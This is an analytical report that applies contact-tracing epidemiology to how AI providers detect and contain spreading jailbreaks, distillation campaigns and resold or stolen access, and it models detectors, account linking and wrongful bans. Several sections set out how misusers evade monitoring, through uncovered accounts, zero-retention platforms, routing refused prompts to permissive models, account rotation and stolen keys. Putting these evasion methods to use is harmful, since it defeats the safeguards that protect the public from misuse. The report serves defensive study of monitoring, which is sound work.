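The warning can be easy to miss. In another of their simulations, people relaxed their precautions slightly, which raised the reproduction number among undetected cases from 1.8 to 2.0. Known cases grew slowly for about 100 days until they reached the tracing limit, then rose steeply without any further change in behaviour. A provider that counts only the accounts it bans could be in a worse position, because bans may level off once its investigators are fully occupied, while cases keep rising. The size of the backlog, or a rise in the share of checked accounts that turn out to be real cases, would probably be a better warning.

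A short break in tracing can do similar damage. Scarabel and colleagues found that if health workers pause tracing, cases may exceed their capacity by the time they resume. The same team using the same methods can then fail to regain control of an outbreak it had contained.

Earlier detection may be a better response than hiring more investigators. Martignoni, Renault and colleagues (2022), in *Downsizing of COVID-19 contact tracing in highly immune populations*, modelled the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador and found that doubling or halving tracing capacity made little difference. Cases stayed below capacity when tracing was efficient, but otherwise near-exponential growth soon overwhelmed even the larger team. Early detection mattered more, so they recommend spending on testing before adding tracers. This is compatible with Contreras and colleagues' findings, since extra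 capacity is most useful when tracing already works and a temporary surge threatens to overwhelm it.

AI providers have an advantage over health workers here, because software can search millions of stored prompts for a known text in one operation. They would run short of capacity mainly where a person has to judge whether an account is misusing the model or whether two accounts are connected. Making classifiers more sensitive raises the detection share but also sends reviewers more false alarms, so beyond some point a provider that flags more accounts may stop fewer cases.

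### Jailbreaks that keep arriving

Even if tracing holds R below 1, outsiders can keep reintroducing the jailbreak, as in the example of the forum that supplied 50 new users a week. Each introduction causes R further cases on average, then R², then R³, and so on. Including the first case, the total is

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

That is two cases at an R of 0.5 and ten at an R of 0.9. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* uses the same formula for the average size of outbreaks from animal diseases that can't yet sustain themselves in people. Epidemiologists call these short outbreaks "stuttering chains". According to *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution*, monkeypox has spread this way, as did smallpox when it was nearly eradicated.

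Chain sizes vary widely around the average. If chance alone decides how many others each case infects, about 41% of introductions lead to no further cases at an R of 0.9. The average is still ten because a few chains become very long. A provider could therefore see a chain of 50 accounts and wrongly conclude that its tracing had stopped working.

Malaria researchers use the same reasoning to judge what a country can reasonably achieve. In an example from *How absolute is zero?*, travellers bring 1,000 cases a year into a country where R is 0.2. Those cases cause about 200 local cases directly, which lead to about 50 more. The country has contained malaria in the sense that the disease can't grow into an epidemic, but it will have about 250 local cases every year for as long as travellers keep bringing the disease in.

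Whether this counts as success depends on the goal. Thompson and colleagues distinguish between eliminating a disease locally, preventing it from growing, and keeping its effects manageable. In 2022 and 2023, Britain aimed only to prevent mpox (formerly called monkeypox) from growing, because it judged that it couldn't eliminate the disease locally in that time. A provider can't eliminate a jailbreak by tracing either if new cases keep arriving. It might accept a steady level of minor fraud, but the same number of cases would be far harder to accept if the jailbreak helped people make biological weapons.

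Steady arrivals also use up investigators' time. If the team that can handle 20 cases a week keeps R at 0.9, two arrivals a week lead to a steady 20 active cases. A third weekly arrival would push the total towards 30, but the team would reach its limit at 20 and lose control. Lowering R to 0.5 would leave only six active cases with the same three arrivals. Reducing R further is therefore useful even when it is already below 1.

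The formula can also be used to estimate R from the share of cases that come from outside. If each introduction leads to 1/(1 − R) cases in total, that share is 1 − R. In Iran from 2014 to 2016, 21% of measles cases were imported, so *Monitoring progress towards the elimination of measles in Iran* estimated R at 0.79. Its separate estimate from the sizes of outbreaks was close, at 0.83.

An AI provider that tried this would probably underestimate R. Suppose it finds 100 cases, traces 50 of them to earlier cases and treats the other 50 as arrivals. It would estimate R at 0.5. But if 30 of those 50 had learned the jailbreak from accounts on the same service that the provider couldn't see, the true R would be 0.8. The estimate falls as coverage gets worse, because the provider counts a local case as an arrival whenever it misses the link to an earlier case.

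Private chat groups make this problem harder because their members may be customers of several providers. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models can disappear from one provider's records and reappear weeks later through a different user, even if no one deliberately moves to a less closely watched service.

Suppose two providers have equally many users, and each case leads to one new case on each service, so that R0 is 2. The first provider cuts transmission from its own cases by three-quarters. Each of them then leads to a quarter of a case on each service, so the provider would estimate R at 0.25 from its own records. The second provider does nothing, and its cases still lead to one new case on each service. R across both services is therefore 1.25. The first provider would see its own chains die out almost immediately, but the number of cases arriving from the other service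 would grow by a quarter with each generation. Even if it stopped its own users from passing on the jailbreak, R would fall only to 1.

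## Linking accounts when contacts are not recorded

Health workers can ask a patient to name recent contacts. An AI provider can't count on people who use jailbreaks to name theirs, so it has to infer links between accounts from payment details, network addresses, timing and the wording of prompts.

Missing a link has the same effect on the threshold as failing to stop a traced account in time. Suppose a provider recognises 60% of the contacts between covered accounts and stops 80% of the new cases it traces this way before they pass the jailbreak on. Tracing success is then 48%. With an R0 of 2, containment in the random-mixing model requires at least 50%, so R would be 1.04 even if the provider could observe every account.

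### Why two accounts may look connected

Two accounts may look alike because one operator runs both, or because two different people got a jailbreak from the same source or one got it from the other. The likeness may also have nothing to do with misuse.

If one operator runs 20 accounts, the provider can act against all of them together. If 20 people copied a jailbreak from one post, each of them has misused the model separately, and the post is worth finding. If 20 students have the same homework, there is no misuse to act on. Mistaking one operator for 20 users would also distort an estimate of R0, because the records would look like one case that led to 19 others even though the operator hasn't passed the jailbreak to anybody.

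| Signal | One operator | One source of a jailbreak | Coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same payment card | Someone pays for several accounts of their own | Says little | A parent or employer pays for several people |
| Same network address | Someone logs in to several accounts | Colleagues may have told each other | Strangers use the same office or public network |
| Same timing | Software spreads work over several accounts | Readers try a new post on the same evening | Customers try a new model on its release day |
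| Same or similar prompts | One program sends the text from many accounts | Readers copied the same post | Students have the same homework |

Payment and network records are most useful for finding a common operator. In February 2026, Anthropic described campaigns by Chinese AI companies to distil its models, or train other models on their answers. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek used the same payment methods and showed identical traffic patterns and coordinated timing. Investigators used request metadata to trace the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. In another campaign, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot.

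Shared infrastructure can also link people who have no connection to each other. Anthropic traced the operator of the orthopoxvirus relay through proxies (intermediary servers that hide where a connection comes from) that the relay shared with a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned. The shared proxies were a sound reason to investigate the operator, but the relay's dozen or more customers were unrelated. Some of the fraudulent accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an investigator who assumed that each network belonged to one organisation would have mistaken three companies for one.

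Timing is weaker evidence unless the provider can compare it with something specific. When Anthropic released a new model during a campaign by MiniMax, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours, but many honest customers also switch on the first day. Anthropic had better evidence because the campaign's timing matched MiniMax's public product plans.

The wording of prompts is the only one of these signals that bears directly on a shared jailbreak. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), investigators searched for patterns of misuse with tools that group and summarise large numbers of conversations. Repeated text can be very distinctive. Alibaba's software, for example, put the same instruction into every request in a campaign that used more than 3,500 accounts at its peak. Khilar (2026) writes in *The Limits of Query Monitoring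 against Distributed Model Extraction* that this text linked the accounts, though Anthropic doesn't say how it linked them. Identical text alone doesn't rule out that many people copied it from one post.

A provider could learn more by intervening. Khilar simulated a provider that slowed down a suspected group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks and checked whether similar accounts took over the work. If they did, the accounts were probably under common control. Because the weeks were random, ordinary changes in traffic rarely produced the same pattern, and the test gave one false alarm in 120 runs without a campaign. But a legitimate team of 20 accounts sharing a work queue triggered it in 82% to 98% of runs. The test also took twelve weeks and would slow down any innocent customers in the suspected group.

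### The comparison with pathogen genomes

Epidemiologists who can't get a reliable list of contacts sometimes compare the genomes of pathogens from different patients. Small copying errors build up as a pathogen spreads, so patients whose pathogens have nearly identical genomes are probably close together in the chain of infection. If two patients on the same ward have clearly different strains, neither infected the other.

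Comparing pathogen genomes is better for ruling out a link between two patients than for proving one. Early in the pandemic, the virus that causes COVID-19 picked up about two mutations a month but passed to a new person roughly every six days. Several patients in a row could therefore carry viruses with identical genomes. Identical genomes can't show who infected whom, or whether an untested person came between two patients.

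Edits to a jailbreak can help link accounts, as mutations in a pathogen help link infections. Suppose account A uses the original text, account B adds a sentence, and account C uses B's version with one further change. The jailbreak probably passed from A's version to B's and then to C's, though other people may have passed it along in between. But there may be no edits to compare. Players in Tensor Trust, for example, reused most attacks without changing a character. People can also copy an old version from a website a year later, which makes a new case look like part of an old chain.

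Dates of first use can also be misleading. Suppose A reads a jailbreak on Monday, sends it to B on Tuesday and first tries it on Friday. If B tries it on Wednesday, B will appear from the provider's records to have taught A. Epidemiologists have a milder version of this problem, because a patient may fall ill after the person they infected. But A might never use the jailbreak, and then the source of B's jailbreak would be missing from the records.

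If the provider only needs to find cases, it can search stored prompts for the jailbreak's text instead of reconstructing the chain. This could find more cases than following contacts one at a time, but it would miss versions that people had thoroughly reworded. It also wouldn't show how many new cases each user caused, which the provider needs to know to calculate R.

### Finding a group from its prompts alone

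Khilar studied how well a provider could detect a distillation campaign when payment and network records did not link its accounts. In the main tests, a campaign had 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 prompts a week. Each account sent only as many prompts as a typical user, so the provider could not identify it by volume.

The data came from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, with each scrambled network address standing in for an account. Khilar designed the detectors using about one million chat turns, then froze the design and tested it once on 17 later weeks of data that had not been used to develop it. Khilar wrote down predictions before each run, and 74 of the 184 predictions in the whole study failed.

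The detectors first convert each account's prompts into a numerical summary of their topics. They subtract whatever was normal in the previous four weeks, then look for a group of accounts that differ from normal in the same way. Finally, they compare this group with the most distinctive groups from earlier weeks.

That last comparison is needed because ordinary users also act alike. A homework deadline can lead hundreds of students to ask about the same problems, and a company's software may send one template from several accounts. A campaign therefore stands out only if it looks more unusual than every group of ordinary users acting alike that week. Khilar calls this the benign-coordination barrier.

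The barrier limits detection however good the algorithm is. Suppose an ordinary group whose prompts look exactly like the campaign's appears in 10% of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in at most 1% of weeks. The detector can then flag the ordinary group in at most a tenth of the weeks when it appears. Since the detector can't tell the two apart, it can also flag the campaign at most a tenth of the time.

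In the 17 test weeks, the three main detectors caught 86% to 100% of campaigns that asked focused mathematics questions. False alarms occurred just under 2% of the time, about twice the intended rate. In the earlier weeks, monitors that judged one account at a time had caught almost none of these campaigns. When one of the group detectors raised an alarm in those weeks, at least 94% of the accounts it flagged were in the campaign, which would give investigators a good place to start. But it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts, so they would still have to find most of the group.

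However, the detectors couldn't distinguish misuse from an unusual shared interest. Khilar also simulated honest customers who tested a model by running a standard set of mathematics questions from ten accounts. These customers set off the three detectors 87% to 100% of the time, as often as the campaigns did.

Coordination among ordinary accounts also changed. In the weeks used for design, the strongest pattern they shared was 1.14 times as strong as in data that Khilar shuffled at random, and in the later weeks it was 2.22 times as strong. A provider would have to keep measuring this on its own traffic, because a detector tuned in one period may perform quite differently in the next.

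Scale is a more serious problem. Campaign accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in the main tests. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both kept false alarms near the intended rate and caught campaigns reliably. A campaign of 50 accounts among 100,000 would make up only 0.05% of the total.

Similar prompts were much more useful when Khilar already knew some of the campaign's accounts. The method started with 15 of the 50 accounts (30%) and added the 50 accounts that most resembled them. This recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign in populations of 2,500 to 10,000. But the conditions were favourable, because Khilar knew the campaign's size and used "oracle" thresholds, which are alarm levels set using test data that a real provider wouldn't have. Only 35 campaign accounts were left to find, so if all 50 additions were new, at least 15 were innocent.

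Prompt similarity is probably most useful in tracing for extending a group of accounts after payment or network records have connected the first few. It may work less well for jailbreaks than for distillation. Each simulated distillation account sent about 33 prompts a week, many on a common subject, but the twelve strangers who learned a jailbreak from a chat group might each use it once and then ask about unrelated things.

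### Why monitoring one user requires a stable identity

Some misuse becomes visible only when a provider compares several requests from the same person. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested "stateful" defences, which keep a record of a user's earlier requests. They simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 prompts. Their system stored up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, and a language model judged them together.

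Brown and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The stored history raised AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller model they had trained specially for the task. The history therefore helped much more when the model could reason well about it.

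The method depends on the provider knowing which requests come from the same user. If one person uses five unlinked accounts, the provider has five partial histories, and perhaps none of them looks alarming. If 1,000 people share a developer's account, the system collects the 30 most suspicious prompts across all of them and may detect a plan that no single person had.

Linking accounts can reunite a user's history when it is split across several accounts, but a mistaken link combines the histories of strangers. For example, a security researcher and a chemistry student who share a university network may each have an ordinary record, but their combined prompts could look like preparation for an attack on a chemical plant.

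### When most flagged accounts are innocent

When few accounts belong to a campaign, most of a detector's flags can be wrong even if it rarely flags innocent accounts. Suppose 50 of a provider's 100,000 accounts belong to a campaign, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or about 1,000 accounts. Even if it also catches all 50 campaign accounts, fewer than 5% of its flags are right. For at least half of them to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than one innocent account in 2,000.

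This 1% is a share of accounts, whereas Khilar aimed for false alarms in 1% of weeks, which can produce a very different number of flags. Khilar estimated that one of the detectors would flag about 160 innocent accounts a week in a population of 100,000. If it also caught all 50 campaign accounts, about 24% of the flags would be correct. But there is no good evidence that it would catch them when they make up such a small share of accounts.

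Tracing can do better than screening every account because it starts from a known case. Suppose 100 accounts share a payment card with known members of the campaign, and 50 of them belong to it. The detector that wrongly flags 1% of innocent accounts would flag about one innocent account at most. The same detector works better here because half of the accounts it examines belong to the campaign, instead of one in 2,000.

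The advantage shrinks as investigators follow further links. Suppose each account leads to five others. A campaign member's account leads to four other members and one innocent account, and an innocent account leads only to other innocent accounts.

| Links from the known case | New accounts | In the campaign | Innocent | Share in the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 25 | 16 | 9 | 64% |
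| 3 | 125 | 64 | 61 | 51% |

These numbers hold only if the campaign never runs out of members. If it has 50 accounts including the known case, only 29 are left to find at the third step, while the investigators still reach about 61 innocent accounts. Even a correct link may lead to harmless activity. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

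Requiring two matching signals reduces false links if the signals are independent. If 1% of innocent accounts share a network with a known case and 1% have similar prompts, only about 10 in 100,000 would match on both by chance. But colleagues may share an office network, a payment card and a standard prompt simply because they work together, so three matches can provide little more evidence than one.

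A stricter rule also makes containment harder. In de Meijere and colleagues' model, requiring contact with two known cases more than doubled the minimum detection share. The threshold models alone can't justify a stricter rule, because R measures only how misuse spreads, not how many customers are wrongly banned. A provider could reduce R to zero by banning every customer, so a coverage target also needs a limit on wrongful bans.

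A provider can also respond to a weak link between accounts with a milder measure than a ban. Anthropic may require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale or access from an unsupported country, and it bans those who don't. An honest customer can then keep the account if they are able and willing to show identification.

### What appeals reveal about wrongful bans

Anthropic (2026) reports that from July to December 2025 it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. The overturned bans were equal to about 3.3% of appeals and 0.12% of all bans, but more than 0.12% of bans may have been mistaken.

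Most banned users didn't appeal. Some innocent people may not have known how, or may have switched to another company. If users who didn't appeal had been wrongly banned at the same rate that appeals succeeded, there would have been about 47,000 wrongful bans instead of 1,700. The true number could be lower, since someone with a throwaway account has little reason to appeal. It could be higher if reviewers upheld mistaken bans. A user banned because of a link to a stranger may have trouble rebutting it without seeing the stranger's records.

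The published totals also combine different kinds of bans. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, the company may ban an account for repeated violations of its usage policy, for breaking its terms of service, or because someone created it in an unsupported location. The totals don't show how many bans resulted from links between accounts, so they can't be used to measure how often those links were wrong.

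Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for the first half of 2026. The share of appeals that succeeded rose to 10.6%, from about 4% in late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). These totals are consistent with Anthropic making more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or with its reviewers getting better at finding mistakes.

A provider could directly measure how often its link-based bans are wrong by rechecking a random sample of them, including bans that were never appealed. If reviewers found 30 mistakes among 1,000 bans, the error rate would be about 3%, give or take one percentage point. The reviewers would need to judge each account by its own conduct, without relying on the original link, or they might repeat the original mistake.

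## Misusers who choose where they are watched

Banning a misuser achieves little if they carry on somewhere else. The threshold formulas assume that nobody does this, and that people with unmonitored accounts are no more likely than anyone else to misuse the model. Those assumptions suit a disease, because a virus can't seek out people who lack a contact-tracing app, but someone who wants to misuse an AI model can look for an account, model or company where they are less likely to be caught.

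### When a few misusers move

Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts and monitors 90% of them. Only 1,000 account holders would use a particular jailbreak, and they pass it to one another at random. If these users are as likely to be monitored as anyone else, the provider monitors 900 of them. With an R0 of 2 and perfect tracing, R is then 0.71.

If 90 of those 900 people move to uncovered accounts, coverage among the people who might use the jailbreak falls to 81% and R rises to about 1. If 270 move, coverage in this group falls to 63% and R rises to 1.40, but the provider's overall coverage falls only from 90% to 89.7%.

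Extra coverage can backfire. If the provider raises its coverage to 95%, it covers 950 of the 1,000 potential misusers instead of 900. But if more than 50 of the 950 move to uncovered accounts in response, it covers fewer than before. Full coverage would leave no uncovered accounts to move to, though potential misusers could still use another company's service or somebody else's login. If more than 19% of them did so and stayed in contact with the rest, R would again be above 1.

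Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes a real case of this kind. A platform for life-science researchers hid its content behind zero data retention (ZDR) and served dozens of scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform's developers did some of their own work through other accounts without ZDR, so Anthropic could examine that work more easily than the research it was worried about. Anthropic began investigating after its biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application, and found that the request would normally have gone through the platform. After Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May, the scientists continued to reach Claude through partner companies with ZDR.

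### Contact among unmonitored accounts

If the people who move to unmonitored accounts mostly know one another, those accounts will tend to have contact mainly with one another. This tendency is self-sorting, which network scientists call homophily. It might arise, for example, among customers of the same reseller who share a chat group.

Let h be the share of an uncovered account's contacts that are with other uncovered accounts. Under random mixing, h is 1 − c. Each uncovered case leads directly to R0 × h new uncovered cases, and the provider can't trace any of them. If h is at least 1/R0, each uncovered case leads to at least one more on average, so the jailbreak can keep spreading among uncovered accounts however well the provider traces the rest. For an R0 of 2, this happens when at least half of uncovered accounts' contacts are with each other, and for an R0 of 3, when at least a third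 are.

A jailbreak can also pass from an uncovered account to a covered one and back. Rizi and colleagues include this route in a more general version of the matrix for random mixing. With perfect tracing, their version gives

R² = R0hR + R0²(1 − h)²(1 − c)/c

The two terms on the right have the same meaning as under random mixing.

For example, suppose the provider covers 90 of 100 accounts, and each account has ten contacts. If the ten uncovered accounts have half of their contacts with each other, the other 50 are with covered accounts and make up only 5.6% of the covered accounts' 900 contacts. With an R0 of 2, an uncovered case leads on average to one uncovered case and one covered case. The covered case leads on average to only 0.11 uncovered cases, and the provider stops the others it would have caused. R is 1.10, compared with 0.71 under random mixing.

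The next table gives R for other values, again with an R0 of 2 and perfect tracing.

| Coverage | Random mixing | h = 30% | h = 50% | h = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.21 | 1.46 |
| 90% | 0.71 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 1.43 |
| 99% | 0.21 | 0.63 | 1.01 | 1.40 |

Under random mixing, raising coverage from 80% to 99% cuts R by four-fifths, but when h is 70%, the same increase hardly changes R. The added monitoring would cover accounts that have little to do with the spread, while users in the unmonitored 1% continued to pass the jailbreak among themselves.

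When coverage is low, however, it helps if covered accounts cluster, so that most of their contacts are also covered. Rizi and colleagues calculated the best amount of clustering for each level of coverage. At 20% coverage, tracing works best when 53% of covered accounts' contacts are also covered. With much less clustering, the provider can trace few contacts, while with much more, covered and uncovered accounts barely mix and the jailbreak spreads freely among the uncovered ones.

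A Swiss study they cite suggests roughly how much people cluster when they aren't trying to avoid monitoring. About 20% of people there used a contact-tracing app, but 70% of the users' contacts also had it. By the formula, for an R0 of 2, tracing with this much clustering lowers R to 1.90, compared with 1.93 under random mixing and 1.88 under the best possible clustering.

This small benefit disappears once coverage reaches two-thirds, and above that level clustering only makes containment harder. Under the random-mixing formula, containing a jailbreak with an R0 of 1.5 or more requires at least two-thirds coverage, so clustering does not help a provider that is close to containing one.

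Nobody appears to have measured h for AI accounts. A provider would need to know it for the people who might use a jailbreak, because the figure for all uncovered accounts could mislead. For example, employees of a bank with ZDR probably talk mostly to each other about their work, but this doesn't spread misuse if none of them wants a jailbreak.

### How long a ban keeps an operator away

Suppose an operator's accounts last L days before the provider bans them, and each takes D days to replace. In the long run, the operator is active L/(L + D) of the time. If accounts last ten days and take one day to replace, that is 91%. The provider would ban about 33 of this operator's accounts a year and reduce the operator's activity by only 9%.

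If operators can pass the misuse on only while they have a working account, R falls in the same proportion. The last column of this table assumes that the provider covers every account and that R0 is 2.

| Account lasts | Replacement takes | Share of time active | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1 day | 91% | 1.82 |
| 2 days | 1 day | 67% | 1.33 |
| 10 days | 10 days | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 days | 10 days | 17% | 0.33 |

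For bans alone to bring R below 1, D must be greater than L × (R0 − 1). With an R0 of 2, replacing an account must take longer than the account lasted, and with an R0 of 3, more than twice as long. This is probably optimistic for jailbreaks, since a banned user can keep posting in a chat group without an account. It is more realistic for a reseller, who has nothing to sell without access.

Spare accounts make bans even less effective. An operator with two accounts, each active 91% of the time independently of the other, would have at least one working 99% of the time. Anthropic found one person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts to produce fabricated political news. In Alibaba's distillation campaign, Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Because that pool already existed, the replacement time was close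 to zero.

Anthropic therefore tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them together. In the example with two accounts, simultaneous bans would bring the operator's active time back down to 91%. But this depends on finding both accounts, and the evidence that links accounts is often incomplete.

Some misuse also takes so little time that a quick ban makes no difference. One customer of a relay used Claude to draft the whole orthopoxvirus grant application in about an hour. Other misuse produces software that keeps working without the account. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the country's intelligence service. Anthropic's ban ended Claude's help with the design but could not affect the platform itself, which ran on the agency's own computers with a local AI model.

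We can't estimate from these cases how often banned operators return. Anthropic says they aren't typical misuse, because it chose the most notable and novel activity it had identified. They may therefore make most misusers look more persistent than they are. But Anthropic can report only the operators it detected, so the best at hiding may be missing. A provider could get a better estimate by following a random sample of banned operators and counting how many it later recognises under new accounts. That count would still be a minimum, because it would miss operators who returned unrecognised.

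### Resold and stolen access

A reseller can shorten the replacement time for all its customers at once. Criminal groups collect stolen keys and logins and sell them through brokers, and fraudulent resellers switch to new keys and logins as the old ones run out. A customer may not notice that the account behind the service has changed. Even after a ban on a whole relay, like the one in the orthopoxvirus case, its customers can look for another supplier.

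Stolen keys can work for weeks too. The ShinyHunters affiliates used theirs for about three weeks, and a hacking campaign against European political parties and media ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, mixing its traffic with that of the keys' owners. If a key's owner has ZDR, it normally covers the thief's prompts as well.

Resold access had become a concern for national security agencies by late 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC said attackers had become faster and more persistent while their costs fell. It mainly blamed widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or "illegal API resellers". It also stressed that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses.

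Resold access, one of the two sources of AI that the NCSC names, still passes through an account somewhere, so a provider has some chance of finding it and cutting it off. The other source is open models, which an attacker can run without an account, so the provider has no account to trace.

### Moving to weaker safeguards

People can also avoid scrutiny by changing models within the same company. The Chinese developer Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Anthropic's Fable model. Fable's safeguards made the attempts less productive, and Zhipu eventually gave up. Anthropic then observed Zhipu employees switching to Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

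A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals worked for several weeks with Claude Sonnet 4, and later with Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic puts both in its weakest class of models, and explains their use by saying that its filters would have blocked the work on stronger ones. It judged that the models gave limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design.

The bird flu researcher ended up with a less capable assistant, so the safeguards did some good even though they didn't stop the work. Zhipu's employees, however, could still use a leading model from one of Anthropic's competitors, so Anthropic's safeguards may mainly have moved the problem to another company.

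The life-science platform divided its traffic more finely, using a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. After the bans in May, its developers changed the service to send biology prompts to more permissive models, and tested that prompts Claude would normally reject didn't reach it. Such routing makes a provider's records misleading, because Anthropic would see fewer dangerous requests from the platform even if its customers were making as many as before.

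Only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's report, a distillation case, involved Fable or Mythos, the models on which Anthropic had begun to require 30 days of storage. This is weak evidence that closer monitoring drove misusers elsewhere, because Fable was available for less than three of the nine months the report covers and the general public can't use Mythos.

### Models that no provider can monitor

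The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run it. Tracing fails because nobody has to log in and the developer receives no prompts. Honest users value this independence from the developer. The technology news site The Decoder points out that they can keep their data private and that no provider can change the model or shut it down. It also quotes the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which sees "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" in these models.

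Open-weight models are usually less capable than the best models available only through a provider. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first matched an open model's benchmark score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177.

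This measure of the gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Among earlier open models, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release and Llama 3.1 405B was 71, so the figures show no simple trend.

Other estimates depend on what the researchers tested. The research group Epoch AI found that open models lagged the frontier by an average of four months on its general capabilities index for the first part of 2026. For cybersecurity, AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model that Zhipu released in June 2026, was four months behind on short tasks and seven on longer simulated attacks. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Public scores may therefore make open models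 look closer to the frontier than they are.

A model several months old may be good enough for a misuser. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* described a test in which GLM-5.2's successor, GLM 5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

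*Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, from the newsletter Risky Business, concludes that limiting access at the provider no longer keeps powerful hacking capabilities away from malicious users. This is probably right for tasks that current open models do well, but it is less convincing for tasks that need the best models. The developers of the life-science platform could already use more permissive models, yet they regained access to Claude within days of the bans, so they apparently still thought Claude was worth the trouble.

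Open models also make a low R a less reliable sign that harm has fallen. Someone who runs a model that never refuses does not need a jailbreak, so if many misusers switch to such models, jailbreaks may die out among a provider's accounts even though the harm continues. If the lag stays at three to seven months, tracing can keep a new capability from these users for only about that long. That delay may still be valuable if it gives software companies time to fix the weaknesses that the new model could exploit.

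### Making evasion harder

Many misusers don't evade monitoring well, or at all. According to Anthropic, people who openly state malicious intent are often not very sophisticated. Even an organised group of Iranian propaganda operators, who hid where they were connecting from, repeatedly told Claude their locations, institutions and roles.

But tracing can fail even if most potential misusers are careless about where they are watched. In the example with 90% coverage and an R0 of 2, it fails if one in ten covered potential misusers moves to an uncovered account. Those who move may also cause more harm than the others, which R does not reflect because it weights every case equally.

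Evasion can be expensive and risky. One group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers sold what it described as cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent customers' requests to another model and stole their Anthropic logins. Buyers who know about such frauds may hesitate to use resellers. But evasion can also save misusers money, at least until the provider closes the account, because resold access can cost less than official access and the owner of a stolen key pays for its use.

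Identity checks help mainly by making accounts slower to replace. If a check raises the replacement time from one day to ten, an operator whose accounts last ten days is active 50% of the time instead of 91%. With full coverage and an R0 of 2, this would lower R from 1.82 to 1. A verified identity can also help the provider recognise someone who returns.

Checks that apply only after a warning sign, like those Anthropic uses for suspected resale, spare most honest customers the inconvenience but miss suspicious accounts that the provider hasn't noticed. Criminals can also get around identity checks by using other people's documents, as one group described by Anthropic had done on financial and marketplace websites. When a thief uses a stolen key, the account may already have passed every check because its owner is a real customer.

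Trusted-access programmes reserve certain capabilities for people or organisations that the provider has vetted. They more directly limit misusers' ability to choose where they are watched, because a provider can withhold a capability from anybody it can't observe, which brings coverage of that capability close to 100%. Anthropic argues that this is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, since a filter can't reliably tell legitimate research from dangerous research when both use the same methods. Anthropic would combine information about the customer and their institution with some stored data.

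The main disadvantage is that honest researchers may fail to qualify. A programme that favours well-known institutions would make it harder for small laboratories to get in, and belonging to an institution doesn't show that a project is safe. Anthropic's biological cases involved working scientists, and the company does not claim they meant harm.

Criminals already try to get into restricted programmes through other companies. One Russian-speaking group stole AI keys from a company that supplied the industry, then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. It tried more than a dozen routes to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. This is encouraging, but the security of a restricted model still depends on every outside company that can use it.

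### Sharing findings between providers

A ban at one company doesn't prevent someone from opening an account at another. In 2026 OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to its service after earlier misuse. Anthropic investigated and found an account that was mass-producing political posts in Kenya, written to look like the spontaneous views of ordinary citizens. Without the tip, Anthropic might have found the account much later or not at all.

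Sharing findings between AI companies is especially useful when one operation uses models from several of them. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps whose users unknowingly talked to AI personas. Claude wrote the conversations, another company's model suggested replies for the real people among the personas, and a third model edited profile pictures. Each company could see only its own part, and a request to edit a portrait looks harmless on its own. Anthropic passed its findings to the other developers.

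Sharing findings could lower R substantially even if the second provider makes only modest use of them. In the earlier example of two equally large providers, R across both services was 1.25 because only the first acted. If the shared findings allowed the second provider to prevent just over a quarter of the transmission from its cases, R would fall below 1.

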